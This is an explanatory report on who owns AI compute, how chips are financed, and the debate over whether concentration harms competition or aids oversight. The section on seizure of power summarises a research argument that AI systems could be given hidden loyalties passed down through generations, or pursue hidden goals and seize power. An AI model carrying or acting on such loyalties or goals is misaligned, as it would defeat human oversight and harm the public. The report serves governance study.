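# Concentrated Ownership of AI Compute: Whether It Is a Governance Concern and How Financing Affects It

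## What hyperscalers, specialised clouds and AI labs do, and how chips are paid for

AI compute consists of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models, and the data centres that hold, power and cool those chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) together owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It estimates chip holdings from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading independent developers of AI models, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest.

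People who work on AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and informal pressures that shape how companies build and use AI, disagree about whether concentrated ownership of AI compute matters. Some fear that a handful of firms will end up with a veto over a general-purpose technology. Others expect a few large owners to be easier to supervise, or see the concentration as the result of ordinary economies of scale in a competitive market. The debate has recently expanded to include finance, because spending on compute has begun to outgrow what even these companies earn, and lenders fund a rising share of it.

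### Why AI needs so much compute

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training runs text through the model and adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve its predictions. A common rule of thumb is that this takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 6 × 10²⁵, operations. One H100, the Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a standard of comparison, performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second at its peak. At that rate, a single chip would need about 950 years. Developers cut that to weeks or months by linking tens of thousands of chips.

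Running a finished model, known as inference, takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, but it happens with every request, and OpenAI has around a billion users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company used roughly half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for inference. In 2024, experiments used more of OpenAI's research compute than final training runs did.

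OpenAI is also the only lab that has published its capacity over time. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI estimates that it grew about seventeenfold in those two years, to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough because chips with the same peak speed can perform quite differently on real work.

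### From the chip designer to the user

The chain from a chip's designer to the person who uses an AI model can include the chip's owner, the building's landlord, a cloud operator that rents out the capacity, and an AI lab. At the campus in Abilene, Texas, part of OpenAI's Stargate building programme, nearly all of these are separate companies.

Nvidia designed the chips at Stargate Abilene, and Oracle owns them. Oracle committed about $40 billion to the order, TechSpot reported. Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency miner that now develops data centres, built the buildings in a joint venture with two investors, Primary and Blue Owl. The venture leases the land from Lancium, a separate developer that supplies the site's power infrastructure, according to Bisnow. Oracle in turn leases the site for 15 years, according to The Decoder, and rents the computers to OpenAI, which uses them for its models.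 By November 2026 all eight buildings were probably running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives the campus just over a million H100-equivalents and 824 megawatts of power for the computers alone.

The financing is split the same way. Crusoe and Blue Owl raised $15 billion in debt and equity for construction, including $9.6 billion of loans from JPMorgan, while Oracle committed $40 billion for chips. That is close to a rule of thumb repeated in *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) that the building is about a quarter of a data centre's cost and the equipment three quarters. The three are economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. Epoch AI estimates Abilene's capital cost at $31.2 billion, well below the two commitments' total of $55 billion, so all these figures should be treated as rough.

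Oracle is both owner and cloud operator at Abilene. Elsewhere, different companies can hold those roles. Microsoft, for example, rents some capacity from smaller specialised clouds and re-rents it to its own customers. Such an arrangement can involve six companies. Nvidia designs the chip, a company like CoreWeave owns it, a landlord owns the building, Microsoft runs the cloud service, a lab runs its model there, and another business uses the model. The landlord can also affect operations. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* warns that the company does not always control the generators and fuel tanks in its leased buildings, and that after a power cut it might have to wait for the landlord to restore supply.

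Google, by contrast, gets around three quarters of its compute from TPUs, chips it designs itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*. When Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs in its own data centres, it fills every role up to and including the lab. When it uses TPUs to choose which adverts to show, it is also the end user.

### Hyperscalers, neoclouds and labs

The industry calls the largest data-centre owners "hyperscalers", though some lists leave out Oracle. They differ from other owners in their size and in having another large business to draw on, such as advertising at Google and Meta, retail at Amazon, or software at Microsoft and Oracle.

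Hyperscalers use their chips in different ways. Amazon and Microsoft run two of the three biggest clouds and rent capacity to the independent labs, Amazon mainly to Anthropic and Microsoft mainly to OpenAI. Anthropic's largest site at the end of 2025 was an Amazon campus in Indiana with Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, equivalent to around 500,000 H100s. Both companies also have in-house AI teams, though these appear to be well behind Google's and Meta's. Oracle mostly rents its chips out. Google, which runs the third big cloud, says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to the cloud business. The other half serves Google DeepMind, its frontier lab, and products such as search and recommendations. DeepMind's share is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a guess of slightly under half of Google's total, including the cloud business's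 own use of Gemini.

Unlike the other hyperscalers, Meta has had no cloud business. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that it used about half its chips for frontier AI and half for the recommender systems that fill Facebook and Instagram feeds. The share used for frontier AI has probably grown since. Meta also rents computing power from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *Meta planning cloud business to sell AI computing power* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta was preparing to sell spare capacity to outsiders. Meta declined to comment. Investors reacted by selling shares in CoreWeave, which closed almost 14% down that day, and in Nebius, a similar company, which closed 17% down, according to Axios' *Meta stock soars as Mark Zuckerberg explores cloud business* (2026).

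CoreWeave and Nebius are neoclouds, specialised companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave, the largest, grew from 10 data centres at the end of 2023 to 43 at the end of 2025, with over 850 megawatts of active power. It had $5.1 billion in revenue in 2025 and lost $1.2 billion. It has no advertising or retail profits to draw on, so it has to raise most of the price of its chips from outsiders, backed by customer contracts that run for about five years on average. According to its annual report, the hyperscalers are its main competitors, and several are also its customers.

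A frontier lab develops the most capable models and sells access to them. OpenAI and Anthropic are independent, while DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are part of hyperscalers and mostly use their parents' chips. Elon Musk's xAI was the exception, an independent lab that owned most of its compute, until SpaceX bought it in February 2026. SpaceX has since agreed to rent Anthropic the whole of its Colossus 1 data centre, around 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site, in a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX is now a lab, an owner and a cloud provider to a rival lab, so the three labels are best read as describing what a company does with a given set of chips. The five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

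### Four ways to pay for chips

Hyperscalers' capital spending was on course for $770 billion in 2026 when Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected it in June. The traditional source is cash flow, the money left over from a company's ordinary business. It has the advantage that no lender gets a say, and it is running short. Meta spent $34.9 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 and ended with free cash flow of minus $2.1 billion, against plus $10.6 billion a year before, according to Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. (Meta also booked a $10 billion legal settlement that quarter, so chips may not account for the whole swing.)

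A company that issues corporate bonds must repay investors regardless of how any one data centre performs, so investors rely on the company's total earnings. The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) calls bonds the hyperscalers' primary source of outside finance and puts their 2025 issuance at over $100 billion, mostly for terms longer than five years.

A company without such earnings can borrow against the chips and its contract with the customer who rents them. CoreWeave finances most of its expansion this way. The lender studies the customer at least as closely as it studies the borrower, because the customer's rent repays the loan.

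The fourth method puts the assets into a separate company, which builds or buys the data centre. Outside investors supply most of the equity, and the company borrows the rest of the money, often from private credit funds (investment funds that lend directly to businesses). A hyperscaler typically keeps a minority stake and signs a long lease. It then makes yearly payments instead of a large payment up front, and most of the debt stays off its balance sheet.

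Suppose a neocloud called Birch wants to buy $100 million of chips. It puts in $20 million and asks a lender for the other $80 million, to be repaid over five years. To show where the repayments will come from, Birch signs an offtake contract, in which a lab commits to rent the whole cluster for five years at $30 million a year. The contract is take-or-pay, meaning the lab owes the money even if it leaves the chips idle. Electricity, rent and staff cost Birch $6 million a year, which leaves $24 million a year for loan payments. Birch pledges the chips and the contract as collateral, which the lender can seize if Birch stops paying.

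The lender charges a benchmark interest rate, say 4%, plus a spread of 6 percentage points for the risk. At 10%, equal yearly repayments come to about $21 million, so Birch can only just afford the loan. The spread depends heavily on the credit rating, a rating agency's grade of how likely a company is to pay what it owes. If the customer were a hyperscaler with a high grade, the lender might charge a spread of only 2 points, and the repayments would fall to about $19 million. A spread of 6 points is realistic for private credit. Aldasoro and colleagues found an average of 6.2 points across a broad group of AI, data and cloud companies, almost the same as for borrowers in other industries.

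Suppose the lab goes bankrupt after two years. Birch still owes $52 million and has no tenant. If the lender seizes the chips and sells them for $35 million, the lender is $17 million short and Birch loses its stake. A backstop would shift the loss to the company that provided it. If the chip designer had promised at the start to rent the cluster should the lab fail, it would now owe $30 million a year for three years, and Birch could keep repaying the loan.

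### Owning, deciding and losing

Three questions run together in most talk of "controlling" compute, and they can have different answers for the same rack of chips.

Ownership of AI compute is less definite than the percentages suggest, because Epoch AI assigns chips to companies without a strict legal test. It credits rented chips to the cloud company, not the lab, and some of the capacity under a technology company's name may belong partly to outside investors or serve as collateral for a loan.

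Who decides how the chips are used also varies. A lab that rents a cluster can normally switch it between serving customers and research. But Microsoft and Amazon also run labs' models on their cloud services for their own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the lab may have no operational control over those chips and so be unable to switch them to research.

The last is who bears the loss if the chips stop bringing in revenue. At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would be left with the hardware and, presumably, the rest of a 15-year lease. If Oracle could not pay that rent, the loss would pass to Crusoe and its partners, and then to JPMorgan or whoever held the loans by then.

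## The case that a few owners of compute hold too much power

Critics of concentrated ownership make three arguments, none of which depends on the others. The first is that owners can use their chips to hold back competing AI labs. The second is that governments and citizens come to depend on companies they can neither direct nor leave. The third and most drastic is that once AI systems can do the work of soldiers and civil servants, a few people with enough compute could take over a state. The first argument rests on business practices that were in place by 2024, while the third assumes AI far more capable than anything that existed when the argument was published in 2025.

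### Exclusion

During the chip shortage of 2023, the AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of large technology companies, published an early version of the exclusion argument in *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023). Vipra and Myers West argue that compute is scarce and that a start-up that wants to train a model usually cannot afford its own data centre, so it has to get credits from a cloud company or sign some other contract with one. Because the cloud company has already paid for its hardware, it has reason to encourage ever larger models, to tie customers to its own cloud and to favour businesses in which it holds a stake. As an example, Vipra and Myers West attribute OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a company that could take investors' money, and then Microsoft's $10 billion investment, to OpenAI's need for compute.

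Law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) make the argument in terms of competition law in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Problems arise when a company sells one layer to businesses it competes with in another. It could charge those businesses more than it charges its own teams, let its own teams use a better model first, or, at the extreme, refuse to supply its competitors at all.

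A cloud provider could also copy its customers' products. Several software firms have complained that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, brought out its own version of a product they ran on its servers. Narechania and Sitaraman worry most about the companies that never start because investors avoid anything a dominant platform might copy. Multi-year contracts, fees for moving data out and staff who know only one system make it hard for customers to leave. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated in 2021 that the top 50 public software companies could add about $100 billion to their combined market value by running their own servers, but most stayed with their cloud providers.

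Narechania and Sitaraman concede that integration has benefits, because engineers who design both a chip and the cloud around it can tune each to the other. Narechania and Sitaraman compare the question to an old dispute over whether American cable companies should have to carry rival internet providers on their wires. The cable companies answered that good service required control of the network, which was partly true but also served their interests. Narechania and Sitaraman leave open whether integration or competition is better for the businesses that build on these systems.

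Put together, the exclusion argument needs four premises:

1. Compute is scarce enough that a lab cannot simply go to another supplier.
2. The owner has its own model, or a stake in someone else's, that competes with the lab.
3. The owner gains more by holding the lab back than it loses in rent.
4. No contract or regulator stops it.

All four claims are empirical, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Competing interests are easy to document, because the owners announce their investments and sell their own models. It is much harder to find out whether holding back a rival would be profitable.

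### What the FTC found in three partnerships

The best evidence about how owners deal with labs comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, which can order companies to hand over internal documents for a study. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet. In the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), staff describe the deals mainly as they stood in September 2024. The public figures and terms they collected look like this:

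| | Microsoft–OpenAI | Amazon–Anthropic | Google–Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in the lab | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Lab's promised cloud spending | "Billions" | At least $4 billion | At least $3 billion |
| Some of the investor's rights | Exclusive cloud provider; board observer until 2024 | Non-voting shares | Non-voting shares |

A good part of the money therefore returns to the investor as cloud revenue. One cloud company reassured itself in an internal document that it was not risking much, since it could resell the computers or use them itself if its partner ran out of money. (Staff blacked out most names to protect trade secrets, so it is often impossible to tell which company a finding concerns.)

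The cloud companies also gained some control over how the labs sold their models. In at least one partnership, the lab could not release a new model through its own service before putting it on its partner's cloud, or reserve a substantially better version for its direct customers. Several contracts limited what a lab could share with other cloud providers, and at least one cloud company got advance notice of important decisions. Staff add that companies had used these rights to varying degrees, and that the rights might have little effect on a lab's day-to-day operations.

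The findings on information are more striking because all three cloud companies also develop their own models. At least one could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. One planned to train its own models on output from its partner's models. Another described its partnership as a bridge until its own model was competitive, and one called its partner a "crystal ball" for what AI infrastructure would need in future years. The companies can also see some information about labs they have no partnership with. Each runs a marketplace where customers can use models from many developers, and at least one tracks how often those customers choose its own models over other developers' and bases business decisions on that data.

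Leaving a cloud provider can be slow even when the contract allows it. OpenAI agreed to move its work to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Amazon and Google offered their own chips only in their own clouds, so a lab that had built its software around those chips would have to adapt it to new chips as well as a new cloud if it left.

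In return, the labs got engineering help, a route to business customers, and discounts, some of them much larger than the ones the cloud companies advertised. FTC staff listed "areas to watch," including the possibility that an owner would limit other developers' access to compute. They did not conclude that the deals harmed competition, and said that reaching that conclusion would take a much wider investigation.

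The commissioners disagreed about that list. Andrew Ferguson voted to publish the study, but in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, he objected to the section on possible harms. He called it speculation based on a quick look at three deals, and told readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He also suggested that AI might be the most serious challenge Big Tech had faced since it became dominant. Lina Khan, then the chair, said in the FTC press release that the study showed how such partnerships can lock labs in and deprive start-ups of key inputs. Ferguson replaced her as chair three days after writing his dissent. In August 2025, Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still described the study's significance as uncertain.

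Ferguson has a point about the possible harms, since staff hedge almost every sentence about them. But he welcomed the account of the contracts, and said the agency must make sure that the big firms do not control AI innovators in order to blunt a threat. The two sides agreed on more than the vote suggests. Both accepted that owners had acquired equity, inside information and some exclusive rights, but they disagreed about whether the effects could be known yet.

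### Shortage, favouritism and refusal

Proponents of the exclusion argument mostly cite cases of shortage. Vipra and Myers West note that in 2023 Microsoft was reportedly rationing access to its hardware and had considered sharing servers with Oracle. Customers of the other big clouds were also waiting for the best chips. The argument would be much stronger with a clear case of an owner that withheld spare capacity from a competing lab.

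FTC staff found that one cloud company wrote internally that same year that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed a burst of capacity to train a model but could not commit to a long contract. A developer told reporters in late 2023 that it was impossible to get AI servers without an existing contract or payment in advance. One cloud company also complained that a few large customers on steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips, and mentioned hoarding.

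The cloud companies in these accounts could not serve everyone, and they seem to have chosen customers who could commit for years or pay up front. A young lab that wanted a thousand chips for a month would have lost out to a large lab with a large contract, whatever the cloud company thought of either. Nobody in these accounts set out to hold back a competitor. Staff did not know whether the company that turned start-ups away in 2023 was still doing so.

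Other cases look more like favouritism. Narechania and Sitaraman cite a report that Nvidia, when chips were short, preferred not to give large allocations to companies trying to compete with it. They also note that Microsoft threatened to cut off search engines that licensed its search data if they used it to train their own AI models. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most advanced chips, put Apple ahead of other buyers during an earlier shortage. All three companies were willing to treat customers differently, and Nvidia and Microsoft apparently did so with competition in mind. But these cases involve chips and search data, and in none of them did a cloud owner turn away a competing lab that it had room to serve.

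Such refusals would be hard to see from outside, because cloud contracts are private and a start-up that still hopes to get capacity has little reason to complain in public.

Perhaps the best objection to the exclusion argument is that an owner who turns away a competing lab gives up its rent, which can run to billions of dollars a year. Google and SpaceX both rent compute to Anthropic, although each has its own competing lab. OpenAI, which once relied on Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider, now also rents from Oracle.

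A defender of the argument could reply that owners are unlikely to refuse Anthropic and OpenAI, since every owner wants customers that large. The evidence of rationing is about small customers. An owner can also benefit from its position while supplying a rival, by taking shares in the rival, early access to its models and a look at its sales figures in return. The FTC's findings support this milder worry, that owners profit from competing labs and learn from them, more than the worry that owners will keep the biggest labs off the market.

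### Accountability

An owner of compute could treat every lab fairly and still have power over people who never chose to deal with it. Marciniak (2026), who studies human rights in the European Union, calls this "private governance" in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*. A cloud or AI company's terms of service can determine what research a university may do with a model, how long the company keeps people's data, and when it may suspend an account. These terms are private contracts, but they work much like laws for a customer who has no other provider.

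Marciniak does not think size is wrong in itself. He considers the risk greatest when four conditions hold at once: the service matters for taking part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, outsiders cannot see how it makes decisions, and they have no effective way to get a decision reviewed. His test is whether people can contest the provider's power in practice, which the existence of a competing product does not guarantee.

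Suppose a regional health service uses an AI model to decide which patients to see first. In principle it can switch to any of several competing models, but if they all run on the same company's cloud, it will still depend on that company after switching. If moving the patient records and retraining the staff would take two years, it cannot credibly threaten to leave. And if the supplier will not explain why the software moved a patient down the list, neither the patient nor the health service can do much about it. This market fails Marciniak's test even though it offers several products.

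Governments can also become dependent on the companies that own AI compute. A state may keep full legal authority over hospitals, schools and police but lack the expertise to check the AI systems they use. Independent researchers could help, but universities without industrial-scale compute often cannot reproduce a frontier lab's claims about its own model. The state then depends on the company for both the service and most of the evidence about whether it is safe.

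Marciniak reviews other people's work and uses examples he chose to illustrate how such dependence arises. He does not try to measure how common it is. He writes that companies can decline to serve particular customers or whole countries, but gives no example.

*The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes one case, though it concerns land rather than cloud services. Officials in Saline, a Michigan township of about 3,000 people, voted to reject a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued and forced a settlement that let them build it. Schneier and Sanders think this is typical, and that local opponents tend to defeat speculative projects that might never have happened anyway, while developers with enough money get their way.

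Schneier and Sanders argue that the data centres are a distraction from a larger problem, the political influence of rich AI companies. They note that political groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions on opposite sides of a New York congressional primary in 2026. Brookings quotes senators from both parties who share the worry about concentrated power. Republican Josh Hawley warned of "a concentration of capital, information, and political power" without precedent in America, and Democrat Elizabeth Warren said that big tech firms have too much power over the economy and democracy.

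Political spending is only indirect evidence about the power of compute owners. If groups linked to two labs that rent nearly all their hardware can spend millions on an election, then political influence comes from being a wealthy AI company, and spreading chips among more owners would not obviously reduce it. The argument from dependence is more specific to compute, because customers depend on whoever runs the machines even if that company gives politicians no money.

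Most of the premises here are empirical. They concern how long switching takes, how much the provider discloses, and whether anyone hears appeals, and the answers will differ between services. The argument also has a moral premise, that people who hold power over important parts of others' lives should have to answer for it even when they use it well. Marciniak draws on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights to support this premise. But the Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. It does not give citizens a direct claim against every business decision they dislike, so the moral premise has to be justified partly on other grounds.

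Governments still have power over these companies, however. By 2023 the United States had barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, as Vipra and Myers West describe, and ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, needed its government's approval even to repair some of the equipment already there. A government that can restrict Nvidia's sales to one of the world's largest markets can presumably make a cloud company explain itself to a hospital. If it does not, it may be unwilling. Schneier and Sanders themselves call the Trump administration an ally of the AI companies and say it has signalled that it is willing to override states' objections to new data centres.

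Export controls show what the US government can do to an American company, but they do little to reassure a ministry in Warsaw that rents from one. The ministry has to worry that the company will cut it off for commercial reasons, and also that the US government will order the company to. Marciniak points out that nobody in this industry is self-sufficient, since American firms need Asian factories and those factories need foreign machines. Europe has some bargaining power through ASML, but a trade negotiation would take too long to help a hospital that has just lost its cloud service. When a government could act but chooses not to, critics like Schneier and Sanders would attribute that to the political influence they object to.

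The dependence may also be temporary. Schneier and Sanders note that Chinese labs such as Z.ai are making near-frontier models smaller and cheaper to run, and that enthusiasts already run shrunken versions of freely downloadable models on their own computers. They think today's building boom could end like the fibre-optic bubble of the early 2000s. A hospital that could run a good enough model on its own computers would depend much less on a cloud company. Narechania and Sitaraman were more sceptical in 2024, because although downloading a model is free, anyone who wants to serve it to millions of people still needs many chips and will probably rent them from the same few firms.

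### Seizure of power

The most alarming argument is that advanced AI could remove a check on dictators, who have always needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to carry out decisions, and workers have to keep the economy running. If enough of them refuse, the ruler falls. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of very capable AI, makes this argument about systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. Someone who controlled enough of these systems could use them to replace the people whose cooperation rulers have needed.

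Compute comes in because it limits how many such systems can run at once. Davidson and colleagues estimate the number by dividing a company's total computing power by the computing power of a human brain:

copies = chips × operations per second per chip × share of time in use ÷ operations per second of one brain

One calculation, based on a projection by Epoch AI, assumes that the largest AI company will have the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips by 2030. At 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second each and 40% utilisation, those chips would perform 8 × 10²², or roughly 10²³, operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI gets as much useful work out of each operation as a brain does, the company could run the equivalent of 1 million to 10 billion brains. An AI system can also work all 8,760 hours of the year, almost five times as many as the average American worker,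 so that would equal 5 million to 50 billion full-time workers. By one estimate, about 20 million people worldwide work full-time in research and development.

The top of this range is 10,000 times the bottom, entirely because nobody knows how much computation a brain does. Davidson and colleagues lean towards the high end, partly because they think recent AI progress makes the lower estimates for the brain more plausible. The same calculation for OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 gives about 14,000 to 140 million copies, a range from the staff of one large company to nearly the entire American workforce. This calculation assumes that AI already matches top experts, and Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that AI would need to be far more capable than it was then to enable a coup.

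They describe several ways a small group could turn such a workforce into political power. A head of state could insist that military robots obey him personally, and a rushed deployment in a crisis might leave it unclear what the robots should do if his orders were illegal. A lab's chief executive could act more discreetly by telling the AI systems that do the lab's research to give their successors a hidden loyalty to him. Each generation could pass this loyalty on to the next, and the army could eventually buy a system that has it.

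A compute owner might also gain too much power just by having much better AI than everyone else. A lab will probably keep its most dangerous systems from the public, for good reasons. Once AI does the research, few employees will need access to those systems either, and senior staff could direct more of the lab's compute to their own projects. Extra compute can make the same model perform much better. Davidson and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1, whose score on a hard mathematics exam rose from about 20% to about 80% when it had more computing time per problem.

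Nearly all the premises are forecasts: that AI will become this capable, that developers can make it loyal to one person, that armies and governments will rely on it without adequate safeguards, and that only a few projects will have the best systems. Events could in principle settle each of them, but possibly too late to do much about it. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power, but they think the danger is bad enough to guard against even if very few would.

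The premise about a few projects bears most directly on who owns compute. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of frontier labs to shrink, because training costs keep rising and because the first lab to automate its own research might race ahead of the others. A government might also merge the labs and pool their chips for security. They acknowledge evidence against this prediction. In a dataset of the most expensive models to train, four groups appear between 2000 and 2020 and more than twenty after that. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, came close to the frontier with relatively little compute. Thieves might steal the best models, and growing profits could attract new entrants. Davidson and colleagues find these reasons weaker than their own, but this is a judgement call, and a reader could easily disagree.

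A sceptic might say that even if all of this is right, it has little to do with the owners of compute. Davidson and colleagues worry about heads of labs, heads of state and generals. Amazon owns the chips that Anthropic uses in Indiana, but Amazon's executives do not decide what values Anthropic trains into its models. An owner who wanted to stage a coup with a tenant's AI would first have to get control of it.

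That holds for a company that only rents out compute, but not for owners like Google, Meta and SpaceX that run frontier labs themselves. Even where the lab is a separate company, the owner may be able to take over its work. FTC staff found that several partnerships gave the cloud company access to some of the lab's core technology. They quote Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared the next day, Microsoft had the rights, the people, the compute and the data to carry on the work itself. He was presumably trying to reassure customers and investors during a crisis at OpenAI, but his remark suggests that a company renting chips to a lab can be closer to running one itself than it appears.

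Davidson and colleagues also mention a route to power through wealth alone. A company with a lasting monopoly on advanced AI might grow so much faster than the rest of the economy that it ended up owning most of the country without breaking any laws. They leave this route out of their analysis and make no claim about how plausible it is.

Anyone plotting a coup this way would have to trust the AI, which is a serious obstacle. Davidson and colleagues accept that systems with hidden goals of their own might help the plotter take power and then take it from him. That risk might deter a cautious plotter, but it would not make anyone else better off if he went ahead.

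Several AI labs with similar abilities could keep one another in check, and Davidson and colleagues agree that the risk of a coup is much higher with a single leading project. They do not think competition removes that risk, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene. But if one project were far ahead, nobody outside it would have the expertise to check its systems for hidden loyalties, and the armed forces would have only one AI supplier.

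## The case that fewer owners make AI easier to oversee

Some researchers think the concentration that worries critics could make AI easier to oversee. A government that wants to supervise advanced AI has to know who is building it and be able to stop them, and both should be easier if a few large companies own the hardware. Using computing hardware to regulate AI is usually called compute governance.

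The fullest statement of the case comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The group had 19 members, five of them at OpenAI. They compared compute with the other ingredients of AI development and judged how far each has four properties that help a regulator:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium |
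| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. A campus like Stargate Abilene is hard to hide, and a regulator can look for similar sites by checking import records and power connections. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

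Compute is excludable because chips are physical objects that their owners can keep from other people. A regulator can block a shipment of chips or order a cloud company to close an account, and the target cannot copy a replacement, as it could with a published algorithm.

Officials can also measure computing power by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's speed, and they can write a threshold for it into law. Sastry and colleagues recommend setting the threshold high enough to exempt universities and small businesses. No similar measure works for talent, because citation counts favour older researchers and certain fields.

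ASML is the only maker of the machines TSMC relies on to make the most advanced chips. TSMC had about 90% of the contract manufacturing market for such chips in 2020, and Nvidia has over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. An agency that wants to know where the chips went can start with the sales records of a handful of companies.

Sastry and colleagues describe many possible uses of these properties without endorsing them all. Governments could require reports of large training runs, keep an international register of chips, steer computing time towards beneficial projects, or let a risky run proceed only if several parties consent. Sastry and colleagues want governments to act during development because a finished model is much harder to track. Running a single copy takes relatively few chips, and thieves could run a stolen copy anywhere.

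They also admit that overseeing AI through compute may become less effective. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires, and some specialised models could be dangerous with very little of it.

The table's last row is mostly about the companies that make chips, so it has little bearing on whether five companies or five hundred should own them. Sastry and colleagues note that a relatively small number of data centres hold much of the compute for frontier AI, but the case for using the owners of those data centres as a regulatory tool came mainly from a second group.

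### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Governments mostly learn about frontier AI from the companies that build it, which have growing reasons to distort what they report. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a second source, the cloud companies that rent out the chips. The proposal is modeled on banking, where governments require banks to identify their customers, keep records and stop suspicious payments instead of monitoring every account for money laundering themselves. Far fewer companies can host a frontier AI model than can take deposits, so the same system should need less supervision for AI.

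Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies secure customers' models against theft, record how much compute each customer uses, verify what customers report about themselves, and enforce the rules by cutting off violators.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 began to put the record-keeping into practice. It directed the Commerce Department to require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a highly capable model. The order provisionally defined such a model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a very large cluster. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but it still shows how such a report would work.

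Suppose a foreign lab called Larch wants to rent 60,000 H100s from an American cloud for 30 days. Before switching anything on, the cloud company checks Larch's name, address and means of payment, and finds out who owns it. Once Larch starts work, the billing system records how many chips it uses and for how long. The cloud company then has to work out whether Larch is training a model or serving one to users. Training usually keeps all the chips busy and exchanging data day and night, while demand from users rises and falls, so the company can probably tell without reading Larch's code. Finally it estimates the total:

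60,000 chips × 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 40% utilisation × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

That is over the threshold, so the cloud company reports Larch's identity and the size of the run to the Commerce Department. Officials can then question Larch. Heim and colleagues would also have the cloud company suspend a customer that lacked a required licence.

The report would not reveal what data Larch used or whether it tested the model for dangerous abilities. Heim and colleagues say that a cloud company cannot currently check such things without access to the customer's code and data. Larch might also split the job between two clouds, each of which would see about 6 × 10²⁵ operations and report nothing. An agency could catch this by combining the records of five clouds much more easily than those of five hundred. (In 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that large training runs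 needed all their chips in one place, which made splitting difficult anyway.)

The scheme has a bigger gap when the cloud company and the lab are the same business. Heim and colleagues insist that a company's internal use must count too. But when Google trains Gemini in its own data centres, it would be reporting on itself, and the intermediary was supposed to solve the problem of unreliable self-reporting. Having few owners therefore suits this scheme only if those owners rent to independent labs and are not labs themselves.

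The U.S. government still requires some customer identification, although the order is no longer in force. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). According to the Federal Register, the recipient must screen remote users, and the applicant must list any who are connected with China, Russia and six other places.

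### The remote-access rule of November 2026

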